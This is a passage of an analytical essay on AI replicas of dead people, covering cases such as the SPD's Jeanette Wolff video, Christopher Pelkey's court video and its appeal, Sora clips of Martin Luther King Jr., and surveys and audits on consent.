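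Ginsburg, who attacked the video in Die Zeit, describes an elderly woman sitting rigidly with her hands folded while two fingers keep twitching. In an almost ghostly calm voice, she gives her name as Jeanette Wolff. She says she is the only female concentration camp survivor ever to enter the Bundestag and lost nearly her whole family in the Holocaust. Someone else wrote her speech, and the video contained historical errors. It moved some people on social media and outraged others, and the party apologised.

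It is not clear whether the group asked Wolff's relatives first. German law probably did not require it to, because the ten-year image right lapsed in 1986 and a respectful tribute would hardly count as a serious attack on her dignity.

The party faced two separate complaints about the video, one about accuracy and one about permission. A historian could have corrected the errors before publication, but the video would still have attributed invented words to Wolff. Asking a grandchild would have shown the family more respect, but it would not have corrected a wrong date.

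The invention was also unnecessary, because Wolff had published an account of the camps soon after the war and spoken about them in parliament. A Bundestag catalogue about members whom the Nazis had persecuted as Jews quotes her saying that, for those who had been in the camps, the only lesson was that barbed wire must never again surround people. The SPD could have asked an actor to read that sentence, with her photograph on the screen. Die Zeit's caption to Ginsburg's essay contrasts the real Wolff, a woman full of contradictions, with a clone that speaks in fashionable phrases. Even a factually accurate script can have this fault, because a press office is likely to write in the style of 2026.

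The SPD could reply that Wolff belonged to the party for most of her life and surely wanted it to remember what the Nazis did. This is good evidence that she would have welcomed a tribute, but weaker evidence that she would have let the party speak as her. The party gains from her authority, so it is a poor judge of how far it may use that authority. It has also changed a good deal since she died.

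### Greta Garbo and SKF

In September 2026 the Swedish ball bearing maker SKF used a digital replica of the film star Greta Garbo in an advertisement, with her family's approval. Garbo made her last film in 1941, when she was 36, and spent the rest of her life avoiding reporters and photographers. The public associated her with a line from *Grand Hotel*, "I want to be alone". According to a 1955 profile in Life magazine, she insisted that she had only said she wanted to be *let* alone.

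The correction is useful evidence because someone who wants to be let alone wants other people to stop making demands on her, and an advertiser who needs a famous face is making one. A wish to be alone is a wish for solitude, which an advertisement made after her death would not disturb.

There is some evidence on the other side. As a teenager in Stockholm, Garbo appeared in short advertising films, including one for the department store where she worked, so she had no lifelong objection to selling things. Her wish for privacy may also have been mainly about her home, her friends and her walks through New York, and an advertisement that uses only her screen image reveals nothing about those. But she was a shop assistant then, and what she did during the nearly fifty years when she was very famous and could have lent her name to products is better evidence of what she wanted.

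Garbo's relatives may have known something about her that outsiders don't, perhaps that she found advertisements funny. If they approved the advertisement for that reason, they were applying substituted judgement. They may instead have thought it tasteful and good for her reputation, which is closer to best interests. Approval alone does not show which standard a family used, or whether it used one. A company that wants to rely on a family's approval could ask for the reasons and publish them.

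The legal value of the family's approval depends on where the advertisement runs. Garbo died in 1990, too early for New York's statute, but an advertiser in Indiana might need permission until 2090. A careful company would ask the family anyway, since they are the people most likely to sue, but it would learn what Garbo wanted only if the family knew.

If the advertisement for bearings is wrong, it is because Garbo would have refused to appear in it. Accuracy hardly matters in this case, since nobody will learn history from the advertisement or take her for an expert on bearings.

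### Joaquin Oliver's parents

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman murdered him and 16 other people at his school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia, founded Change the Ref to campaign against gun violence, and they have repeatedly made their son part of that work. A 2020 video used his likeness to urge young people to vote in the first presidential election for which he would have been old enough. In February 2024, recorded calls to members of Congress used a copy of his voice, with a message explaining that his parents had recreated it with AI. In August 2025, on what would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, the former CNN correspondent Jim Acosta interviewed a replica of him online.

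The interview went further than the earlier video and calls, in which the campaigners had chosen the words beforehand, because the replica answered questions. When Acosta asked it how to solve gun violence, it recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement, a list that a language model might have produced for a replica of almost anyone.

When Joaquin was about twelve, he wrote a letter for school supporting background checks for people buying guns. His parents can fairly say that he was on their side, and few proxies have such specific evidence to rely on. But the letter doesn't show that he would have wanted to become the face of a campaign, or what he would have thought about gun laws at 25.

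Many viewers found the interview ghoulish. Some asked why Acosta had not interviewed a living survivor of a school shooting. Others accused him of exploiting the family, and Manuel Oliver answered them in a video. He said the interview had been the parents' idea and Joaquin had a lot to say. He also said that people who objected to the AI had the "wrong problem", and that the real problem was that someone had shot his son.

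This is a good answer to the charge that Acosta exploited the family, because the parents plainly wanted the interview. It is a weaker answer to the viewers who would have preferred a living survivor. A survivor can remember something new, refuse a question or disagree with Manuel Oliver about gun laws. Even if the replica did these things, the audience would not learn what Joaquin remembered or thought. Someone can also be horrified by the shooting and still think a machine should not answer questions on Joaquin's behalf.

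Manuel Oliver has a legal right as executor, and both parents have a strong moral claim. They raised Joaquin, they have been open about using AI, and he had begun to support the cause himself. It would be harsh to treat them like a company that wants a celebrity's face. But they can demand stricter gun laws in their own names, as they have for years. The replica adds Joaquin's face and voice, and nobody can supply his agreement to that.

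### Christopher Pelkey's statement in court

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who was 37, after a confrontation at a red light in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter at a second trial. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI replica of her brother addressed the court.

Arizona lets victims' families give their statements in any digital format, the family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, told the Copper Courier and other outlets. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that Gattuso hesitated at first because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court. Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and the video came last. It mixed real footage of him with synthetic passages that Wales had written. The replica first said it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through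 AI", then thanked the people who had spoken and told Horcasitas that in another life the two men might have been friends.

The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Judge Todd Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half, the longest term he could impose because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. He said "I loved that AI", and said Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas seemed genuine and fitted what he had heard about Pelkey that day.

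Legal opinion at the time was mixed. The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that Gary Marchant, a law professor who sits on a state Supreme Court committee on AI, thought the video's value outweighed its prejudicial effect in this case, but could imagine other cases in which such a video would be very prejudicial.

### What the appeal court decided

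On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals affirmed Horcasitas's conviction but vacated his sentence for manslaughter and sent the case back for resentencing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Because Horcasitas had not objected to the video at the hearing, he had to show fundamental error, a harder test than the one used in an ordinary appeal. The three judges found that he had met it.

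The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, Pelkey, and believed he would have said these things, and because they matched a statement that Pelkey himself had written and that his brother read aloud in court. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencings.

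The judges compared the video with photographs of a dead police officer's children at his grave, which Arizona's Supreme Court had allowed in an earlier murder case, *State v. Rose*. The photographs recorded a real event, but the judges wrote that Pelkey's replica presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". It therefore removed the "interpretive distance" between the family's belief about what he would have said and his own voice. The judges did not object to the real footage.

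The opening disclosure did not make the video acceptable to the judges, partly because the replica later called itself a true representation of who Pelkey had been. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Arizona*, an article for the Austrian fact-checking group Mimikama, explains that the notice told viewers how Wales had made the video, but not where its words and feelings came from. A viewer can know that a face is synthetic and still believe that the real person held the opinions expressed.

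The judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it "played a role". They concluded that relying on it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Wannenmacher points out that the ruling does not ban replicas of the dead in general.

The court was protecting Horcasitas, so it did not need to ask whether Pelkey would have agreed to the replica. His signed permission would not have solved the problem. Even if he had written in 2020 that his sister could use his face and voice however she liked, the court would still have heard her guesses about his views. Consent can make a replica acceptable to the person it depicts, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe what the replica says.

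### Stacey Wales's account

Wales said at Harvard on 27 October 2026 that she had wanted the video to show the judge her brother as a person, because he might otherwise know him only from autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that she had also wanted the longest sentence the law allowed. But she tried to keep her own anger and bitterness out of the script, and to avoid anything she wasn't sure her brother would say, so the replica did not ask for a particular sentence. She said she also did not have it forgive Horcasitas, because she did not know whether her brother would have.

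In the video, the replica told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Strictly, this is a statement of belief and not an act of forgiveness, so Wales's account is consistent with her script. Wales chose the words carefully, but when her brother's replica spoke them, the judge understood them as him forgiving his killer, and several news reports described the video in the same way.

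This is a serious problem for substituted judgement when a proxy uses a replica. If Wales had said in her own voice that her brother believed in forgiveness but she couldn't be sure he would have forgiven this man, the judge would have heard both the evidence and the doubt. A replica that speaks in the first person can hardly express that doubt. Kathleen Coleman, a professor of classics who spoke at the same event, warned against scripting the dead even when relatives feel certain, because "Nobody is ever completely predictable."

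Wales disputes part of the criticism. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that no jury had seen the video and that the judge had mentioned it only once in about half an hour of remarks. Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt of his remarks in the opinion refers to it several times. Wales accepted that she had meant to sway the judge, but asked why a family should not use every means it has to convey 37 years of life in a two-hour hearing. The court partly answered her question by approving the real footage, which also shows what Pelkey was like.

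The family respects the ruling, and Wales says she is ready to read the same words herself at the new hearing, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told Gault. Under the court's reasoning, the delivery matters a great deal, because everyone will know that a sister is describing her brother when Wales reads the script. But she still calls the sentiment his, and the judge will have to remember that it is her estimate of his views.

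### Dead public figures on Sora

Pelkey's sister was the sole author of his replica. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. That autumn, it let millions of strangers make similar replicas of almost any famous dead person. Living people had to opt in before other users could put them in a clip, but OpenAI at first required nobody's permission for dead "historical figures".

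Users soon made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. wrestling with Malcolm X and making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, The Washington Post reported. King's daughter Bernice asked people to stop. Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz called the use of her father's image deeply disrespectful.

Zelda Williams had made a similar plea in early October, when she asked strangers to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams. She asked them to stop doing this "to him and to me", and said it was not what he would have wanted. The trust her father set up may not help her, because it restricts commercial use of his likeness, and a clip that a fan makes for fun is not obviously commercial.

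OpenAI first said that representatives of people who had recently died could ask it to block their likeness. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced in a joint statement that the company had paused videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. They acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting such people, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Estates could ask OpenAI to exclude a person. In March 2026 the company announced that it would close Sora, so the opt-out now matters mainly as an example for other services. Closing the app does not remove clips that users have already copied elsewhere.

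An opt-out is much better than nothing for a family like King's, whose estate has gone to court over his speeches and could get OpenAI's attention within weeks. But it treats everyone else's silence as permission. A survivor's grandson would first have to learn that somebody had made a clip, then find the right form and prove that he represented her. If a survivor's whole family died, nobody could opt her out. OpenAI asked living people for permission before others could use their faces, so it evidently knew how to build an opt-in system. It could have allowed replicas of dead people only when their representatives had agreed.

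The free speech argument has some force here, as it does for satire and biography. It supports allowing a clip that comments on King's politics, but gives little support to one with monkey noises, an old racist insult. It doesn't support the idea that a company must supply the tool for making such a clip.

### Invented victims and the memorials' letter

The objections so far all concern replicas of real people, but in January 2026 German memorials and archives also protested against images of people who never existed. In an open letter, published in English in Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), they complain about a surge of fabricated scenes from the Nazi period on social media. The Arolsen Archives, which hold records of Nazi persecution and also published the letter, list examples such as reunions between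 prisoners and their liberators, and children crying behind barbed wire. The Star's *Clickbait and 'AI slop' distort memory of Holocaust* (2026) describes another image, of an emaciated and apparently blind man standing in the snow at the Flossenbürg camp.

The letter distinguishes two motives. Content farms, which produce posts in bulk for advertising revenue, use the Holocaust because it reliably moves people. Other posters want to blur the facts, swap the roles of victims and perpetrators or spread revisionist accounts. The Star's *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* (2026) reports that the institutions asked the platforms to look for such images without waiting for user reports, label them clearly and prevent anyone from earning money from them. Gedenkstättenforum's (2026) version of the letter, dated 27 March, lists further signatories.

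The blind man never existed, so there was nobody to ask for permission, and he has no relatives to offend or wishes to ignore. The wrong must therefore be to somebody else. Viewers may take the picture for a record of what happened. The memorial at Dachau warns that people who see many fakes also begin to doubt authentic documents. A picture of an invented prisoner can therefore weaken trust in evidence about real ones.

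Novels and films about the Holocaust show that inventing a victim is not always wrong, but the picture from Flossenbürg imitates a photograph. A clear label would help more here than it did with the replica of Pelkey, because viewers who know the prisoner is fictional have no reason to attribute any thoughts or words to a real person. The labelled image could still be sentimental or made for money, which the memorials also object to.

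The letter also concerns real people, living and dead. It calls for an online world in which strangers cannot exploit the life stories of survivors and their descendants for profit. Permission matters here too, because a content farm can take a survivor's story from a museum's website and illustrate it with invented pictures without asking her.

A 23-second clip of Anne Frank falls between the two kinds. The World Jewish Congress published it in June 2025 as part of an educational campaign. In it she smiles, looks down and begins to write, but the only known film of her is a different one. Axelrod, in *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?*, quotes a survivor's daughter who was delighted that anyone could animate such photographs. The clip gives Frank no words, and she did sit and write, so it misrepresents her far less than a chatbot that answers in her name. But a pupil who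 finds it without its caption could easily mistake it for a real record of her.

### The cases compared

The table's second and third columns cover permission, and the fifth covers whether the audience could tell that the replica was artificial. A maker who does well on one of these may still do badly on the other. Pelkey's sister told the court immediately that the replica was artificial, but she had no instructions from him. Even if SKF's replica of Garbo had misled nobody, that would not show that she would have agreed to it.

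| Replica | Who approved it | What the person had said or done | Purpose | What the audience could tell | Main objection, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeanette Wolff | The SPD's parliamentary group; unclear whether relatives did | Wrote and spoke about the camps in her own words | A party's commemoration | The replica gave its name as Wolff | Invented words and errors; the party apologised |
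| Greta Garbo | Her family | Wanted to be "let alone"; made advertisements as a teenager | Advertising | A film star who died in 1990 | Her decades of privacy |
| Joaquin Oliver | His parents, one of them his executor | Supported background checks as a schoolboy | Campaigning for gun laws | His parents said openly that they had used AI | Ghoulish, and living survivors were available; his father defended it |
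| Christopher Pelkey | His sister, who wrote the script | Left a written statement, which his brother read in court | Influencing a sentence | The replica said at the start that it was AI | His sister's guesses in his voice; the court ordered a new sentencing |
| Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora | Nobody | Left speeches and writings, but nothing about replicas | Mostly jokes and abuse | Sora added a watermark, which users could remove | Degrading clips; OpenAI paused them at the estate's request |
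| Invented camp prisoners | Nobody could | Never existed | Advertising revenue or revisionism | Often nothing | False evidence about real crimes; memorials asked platforms to act |

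## What experiments and surveys find about consent

Public reactions to the replicas of Wolff, Garbo and Joaquin Oliver mix several objections. People who disliked the SPD's video may have minded the invented words, the party's motive or just the twitching fingers, so their complaints don't show how much Wolff's permission would have mattered. An experiment can isolate the effect of consent by giving randomly chosen groups stories that differ only in what the dead person wanted.

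### Iwasaki's experiment

Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University, reports an experiment on consent in *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024). In August 2023, 222 American adults from online panels read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends find a company that offers to recreate her as a "virtual android" from the texts, audio and images she left behind. The friends don't know what she would have wanted. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be, from a societal perspective, for the friends to use the service, on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). They then rated it again, assuming her parents had agreed.

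After asking respondents what they would want for themselves, Iwasaki told 114 of them, chosen at random, that Catherine had agreed while alive to let her friends and family recreate her with AI. The other 108 learned that she had objected. Both groups then gave a final rating.

| What respondents knew | Unacceptable (1 or 2) | Neutral (3) | Acceptable (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 76.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
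| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 56.8% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| She had objected | 88.9% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| She had agreed | 25.4% | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Ratings shifted 2.1 points further towards acceptance among people who learned she had agreed than among those who learned she had objected. This is a very large effect on a five-point scale, but it compares consent with refusal rather than with silence, because Iwasaki could not afford a third group that never learned her wishes. The published averages imply that news of her agreement raised ratings by about 1.6 points, while news of her objection lowered them by about half a point. Most respondents had already treated her silence as close to a refusal, so the average started at only 1.8 and her objection could not lower it much further.

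*Resurrection Consent* (2024), an article from De Gruyter, the journal's publisher, reports that around 40 percent did not find the replica acceptable even with consent. That figure includes people who were neutral, and only a quarter of the group called it unacceptable.

Everyone considered the parents' agreement before learning what Catherine wanted, so that agreement may still have influenced some people's final ratings. Iwasaki also excluded anyone who failed either of two comprehension questions, and only 65 percent passed both.

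For a museum, the main limitation is that Catherine had consented to the exact use proposed, including what material would be used, by whom and for what purpose. Respondents never had to decide whether her permission covered something she hadn't mentioned, which is what a museum usually needs to know.

### The default rule Iwasaki recommends

Iwasaki also asked respondents to imagine themselves as Catherine, with a chance to state their wishes before the accident. About 59 percent would have opposed letting their friends recreate them, 28 percent would have agreed and the rest were neutral. Iwasaki tentatively concludes that the law should forbid replicas of the dead unless the person had opted in.

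A simple model supports this conclusion. Suppose a replica would be worth *b* to a person, where *b* is negative if she dislikes the idea, and let *e* be the burden of recording her wishes, in money, time or unpleasant thoughts. If the law forbids replicas by default, she will record her consent only if *b* is greater than *e*. If the law allows them by default, she will record a refusal only if *b* is less than −*e*. Anyone in between stays silent under either rule, so the second rule lets others replicate people who mildly dislike the idea. When most people dislike the idea, forbidding replicas by default protects more of them and gives fewer people a reason to record their wishes.

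The survey measures what people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it or how much effort they would make to record their wishes. Iwasaki also acknowledges that a default can change what people prefer, as research on organ donation suggests. Still, the result gives some empirical support to the opt-in rule that Spitale and Germani defend on moral grounds.

Harbinja, Morse and Edwards (2025), in *Digital Remains and Post-mortem Privacy in the UK*, surveyed 1,766 UK adults and found that people want control over the data they leave behind, but few know about or use the existing tools for managing it. This is further evidence that an archive can't treat silence as permission, because people who care about what happens to their data may still leave no instructions.

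### Whether people would agree to a replica of themselves

Other surveys have found less willingness than the 28 percent in Iwasaki's sample, though they asked different questions. In a YouGov survey reported by TechSPARK (2018), one in ten people under 65 in Britain wanted to become a chatbot after death so that their loved ones could still "talk to them". The company Death.io commissioned the survey years before most people had used a capable chatbot. Wanting a replica is also a stronger attitude than agreeing to let grieving friends make one.

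Acceptance was lower still in Japan, where 2,749 people answered an online questionnaire in about 2022 on which of eight uses internet companies could make of their posts and photographs after they died. Only 4 to 5 percent would accept an AI system that answered other users' questions based on their posts. More people accepted it if the company paid them while they were alive than if it paid their heirs or nobody. With payment in their lifetime, 11 percent of those aged 18 to 29 would accept it. Hardly anyone would let strangers parody photographs of them, even for money.

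Part of the gap between the American and Japanese results must come from the wording. Iwasaki asked about friends in mourning and offered a neutral answer, while the Japanese questionnaire described a service open to the general public and counted an unticked box as a refusal. Culture probably matters too. When Facebook users in Japan, the United States and France answered the same question about their posts, 68 percent of the Japanese wanted them deleted after death, compared with an average of 50 percent across the three countries. That question was about posts, so it doesn't show how much of the difference over replicas is cultural.

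In all these surveys, most people would not choose a replica for themselves. Survivors who sat for Dimensions in Testimony are an exception, and a survey about an android for one's friends is a poor basis for predicting what those survivors would think of a new museum exhibit.

### Whether relatives may decide

Parental agreement raised acceptance of Catherine's replica from 11 to 27 percent, but most respondents still found it unacceptable. Catherine's own agreement had a much larger effect. When people imagined being the parents, only 17 percent would have agreed to let their daughter's friends recreate her, fewer than would have agreed to a replica of themselves.

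A poll on the rewards site Tellwut, *AI and Posthumous Re-creations* (2025), seems to point the other way. Of about 2,600 voters, 73 percent said that families of dead celebrities should have control over AI recreations of them, and 9 percent said they should not. The sample is weak because people choose to vote in return for points towards gift cards. The question also came straight after a reminder that Zelda Williams had asked strangers to stop sending her videos of her father.

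The two results are compatible because control includes the power to refuse, which respondents may have had in mind. It is reasonable to guess that the public would let relatives block a replica more readily than approve one, but neither survey had separate questions about the two.

People may also judge a relative's records differently from a relative's replica. Japanese university students in one survey wanted to keep the social media accounts of people close to them but have their own erased. Old messages are a keepsake, and keeping them does not attribute new statements to the person who died, as a replica can.

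### Commercial, educational and private uses

Several surveys cover AI in films and advertisements, though usually without mentioning consent. In *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), YouGov asked 1,106 adult U.S. citizens whether various uses of AI by filmmakers were acceptable. For "Re-creating actors who are deceased", 18 percent said it was acceptable, 59 percent said it was unacceptable, and 23 percent weren't sure. Acceptance was 23 or 24 percent among people under 45 and 13 percent among those 45 and older.

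Much of the hostility to replicas of dead actors may be hostility to replacing actors with AI, so it shouldn't be read as a demand for the dead actor's permission. In the same survey, 18 percent accepted an AI character in a role that a human would normally play, and 65 percent did not, even though an invented character has no wishes to violate. Respondents were much more accepting of translation, with 45 percent accepting AI-generated dialogue in a language the actors don't speak and 33 percent opposing it. Of all the poll questions, this one is the closest to the case of the Spanish version of Hanna's testimony, but it concerns actors, and viewers may care less about a film star's exact words than about a witness's.

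YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads* (2026), a July poll of 2,012 British adults, found that 45 percent accepted synthetic performers being used for humour in advertisements, 23 percent for product demonstrations and only 6 percent for health claims. These performers are not necessarily replicas of real people. The pattern suggests that people worry most when they might rely on what the performer tells them. If so, they may be stricter about testimony than about entertainment.

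Researchers studying dead celebrities in advertising have tended to examine whether the advertisements work. Aboulnasr and Song (2025), in *Emotional Responses to Digital Resurrections*, studied consumers' emotions, their attitudes to the brand and whether they felt deceived. Such results are useful to a company like SKF before it uses Garbo's likeness, but they don't show whether she would have objected to the advertisement.

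Interviews let people explain more fully what their answers depend on. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, based on interviews in Guangdong, China, in October 2024, finds that people's acceptance of chatbots of the dead depends on who uses them, when and under what conditions. The 69 stakeholders interviewed for *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* mostly wanted some form of governance but disagreed about which. The study recommends rules that are proportionate to a replica's purpose and use and that protect the dignity of the dead. Neither study shows how common these views are in the wider population.

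All of these studies find that purpose matters, but none compares commercial and educational uses of the same dead person. A museum therefore can't cite them to show how much more readily the public would accept a survivor's replica in a lesson than in a donation appeal.

### Museum visitors, mourners and survivors

Studies of museum replicas mostly measure the visitor's experience. Kolb, in *Evaluation of the Interaction with a Digital 3D Testimony*, asked people who tried the first German-language interactive testimony about its picture and sound, its ease of use, the relevance of its answers, and how authentic and moving they found the witness. The USC Shoah Foundation, in its Illinois survey, also asked whether the technology helped visitors connect with Gutter's story. High scores on such questions show that a replica works for its audience, but not whether visitors would approve of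 using it elsewhere or had thought about permission at all.

Mourners who have used a replica can describe it from experience. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), 16 people aged 22 to 50 each chose a relative or friend who had died and talked to two generative replicas based on their own description of that person. The study compared a replica that represented the dead person with one that spoke as though it were them. The researchers obtained the participants' informed consent and reminded them that they could stop. But only people willing to talk to such a replica could take part, so those most likely to object on a dead parent's behalf would have stayed away.

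Survivors' reasons for taking part have had little systematic study. *Who Wants to (Digitally) Live Forever?*, a study of narcissism and the desire for a digital avatar, notes that nobody had examined why people joined projects such as Dimensions in Testimony.

### An experiment on later uses

None of these studies keeps a person's original consent the same while varying the later use. Iwasaki varied the consent but not the use. The Japanese questionnaire varied the use, but it asked people to permit or refuse each one directly, so there was no earlier consent to interpret.

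The missing experiment would be simple to run. All participants would read that Hanna let a museum film her for an exhibit, said "Use it to teach people" and has since died. Researchers would then randomly assign each participant to read about one of four later uses of the footage.

| | Her recorded words | A new script in a clone of her voice |
|---|---|---|
| **A school lesson** | The museum plays her clip to a class | The clone reads the class a text that staff wrote |
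| **A donation appeal** | The museum puts her clip in an advertisement | The clone asks viewers for money |

Researchers could compare the rows to see how much the purpose matters, and the columns to see how much the new words matter. If answers varied about as much as they did in Iwasaki's study, roughly 125 people in each group would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference between any two groups.

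Participants should answer three separate questions: whether Hanna agreed to this use, whether the museum may go ahead without asking anyone else, and whether the use is acceptable. Iwasaki asked only the third, but a participant's answers may differ. For example, a participant might think that Hanna's words cover the advertisement and still find it tasteless, or think the cloned lesson worthwhile but believe that she never agreed to it. A follow-up could show participants a private letter in which Hanna welcomed fundraising, to test whether they think an intention she never communicated widens her consent.

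The results would matter more under some accounts of consent than others. If conventions help determine what a permission covers, as Dougherty holds, it matters how most people understand "Use it to teach people". If only Hanna's intention counts, a poll of strangers is weak evidence of that intention.

Researchers could also compare age groups, as Rosenthal (2025) did in *Can AI make Hitler cry?*, a study of AI in Holocaust education across four generations. Asking living survivors the three questions about their own recordings would be even more useful. Too few survivors are alive for precise percentages, but museums would also learn what each survivor who answered wants.

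## What replica services disclose about permission

A woman who learns that her brother has uploaded their dead mother's voice messages to a replica service needs to know what the company asked of him and how she can object. Unless she opens an account, her only source is the company's public pages. Shi and DiFranzo examined those pages for 93 services in an audit dated August 2026.

### How the audit worked

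Shi and DiFranzo searched the web, app stores and product directories for terms such as "griefbot", "memorial voice clone" and "posthumous avatar". They included services whose public pages described preserving or simulating a dead person or pet. They included a general voice, image or video tool only if its maker publicly described a use such as memorials or copying a particular person. They excluded ordinary funeral pages and anything behind a login. They closed the sample after a final check on 30 April 2026, when new searches found only duplicates and products that did not meet these criteria.

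Fifty-three of the services are for dead people, and 24 of those only host static memorial pages. Another 17 are for pets. The remaining 23 copy a voice, likeness or personality and need not involve death, though a family could later use the copy as a memorial.

In the audit, public information counts as "thin" if it is missing, ambiguous or generic, or if it depends on what the person asking requests. A company whose help page says only "contact us" would have thin information about objections, even if its staff resolved every complaint within a day. The audit therefore measures what an outsider can find out, and the company may do much more than that.

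| Information coded as thin | Dead humans (53) | Pets (17) | Other replica tools (23) | All (93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consented, or had authority to create the replica | 51 | 17 | 14 | 82 |
| How to object and what happens next | 49 | 15 | 18 | 82 |
| How to delete the replica or export the material | 45 | 12 | 20 | 77 |
| Where the replica's words come from | 19 | 6 | 19 | 44 |

Only two of the 70 services for dead people and pets gave reasonably clear information about consent, compared with nine of the other 23 services. The figure for dead people is partly due to a coding rule that classed all 24 static memorials, as a group, as giving little information about consent. Excluding them makes little difference, because 27 of the other 29 services for dead people also gave little information.

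### Easy to create, hard to contest

Services give clear instructions for making a replica by uploading photographs, adding messages, choosing a voice and describing a personality, but they usually give much less guidance on how to stop one. Only 11 described a proper procedure for impersonation or takedown requests. Fifty-two offered a generic reporting process, 12 gave only an email address and 18 showed no way to make a request.

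The services also require little of the person uploading. Across the whole sample, 53 services relied on the uploader's word about the person represented, and 12 were unclear on this point. Another 14 featured people who record themselves while alive, 11 described identity checks, and 3 relied on a contract with an organisation. The number of services for dead humans is also 53, but this is a coincidence.

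The results are better on where a replica's words come from. Forty-five services are limited to scripts or recordings, though these probably include many static memorials, which don't generate conversation. Another four tie what the replica says to identifiable sources. Thirty-four services clearly label their output as synthetic, but a daughter can't tell from that label whether her father said a sentence or a model generated it.

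Leaving is also difficult, since only 15 services offered a clear way to export a family's material and 25 offered none. Export matters because these companies can fail. CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief* reported in June 2024 that StoryFile had filed for bankruptcy protection, owing about $4.5 million, and was setting up a system to give families their recordings if it closed.

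One person did the main coding, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have disagreed about what counts as thin. Shi and DiFranzo marked 20 services as low-confidence, but without those, consent was still thin in 64 of 73, almost the same share as in the full sample. They searched mainly in English, so the counts don't represent the markets in China, South Korea or Japan. They also opened no accounts and sent no complaints, so a company with strict checks at sign-up could look lax in the audit. The sample is mostly consumer products, and the audit does not discuss museums.

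### Whether other reviews agree

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested the step that Shi and DiFranzo could only read about. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the testers used existing audio of an employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which the testers thought a user could easily get around. The companies may have tightened their checks since March 2025, but the test shows that some accepted the uploader's word.

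In *Security and privacy implications of AI-mediated grief*, Ali and Weiss (2026) reviewed the documents of Replika, Eternos and HereAfter AI and found that the services' identity checks seemed inadequate to stop one person from posing as another.

*Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026), a legal article on consumer replicas, gives a more favourable account of consent checks. Platforms frequently ask users to enter a one-time code or read an acknowledgment aloud, and the video company Synthesia requires a live consent recording by the same person who appears in the footage. These checks work for a living person who wants to copy herself, but a company that replicates a dead person has to rely on something she recorded earlier or on somebody else's word. That may be why the audit found clear information about consent mostly among tools that are not specifically for the dead. Binker Cosen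 is more pessimistic about what happens after a replica is created, partly because users can rarely move a trained replica to another platform.

For *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tested four services for about two days each, using their own recordings and messages. Almaya and HereAfter retrieved what they had recorded. Séance AI and You, Only Virtual generated replies, and at times a service entirely fabricated a memory. Séance AI's replies stayed upbeat and included emojis in a conversation about a death by drowning. Because the researchers supplied their own data, the study doesn't show whether any service would have stopped them from uploading a stranger's.

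A family may not need a dedicated service to make a replica. Scientific American reports that some people have prompted ChatGPT or Gemini to play the dead person. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) describes preliminary tests in which ChatGPT declined to impersonate someone who had died, while the companion app Replika agreed. ChatGPT might respond differently to another prompt or after an update. If many people make replicas with general-purpose chatbots, an audit of specialist services will miss them.

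### Four replicas and what the person had agreed to

A phrase like "the uploader's word" covers very different people, from a son recording his willing father to a stranger with a few video clips. Shi and DiFranzo compare four cases but decline to rank them on one ethical scale. The people replicated in the first two cases took part while alive, but nothing on record shows that the other two ever agreed.

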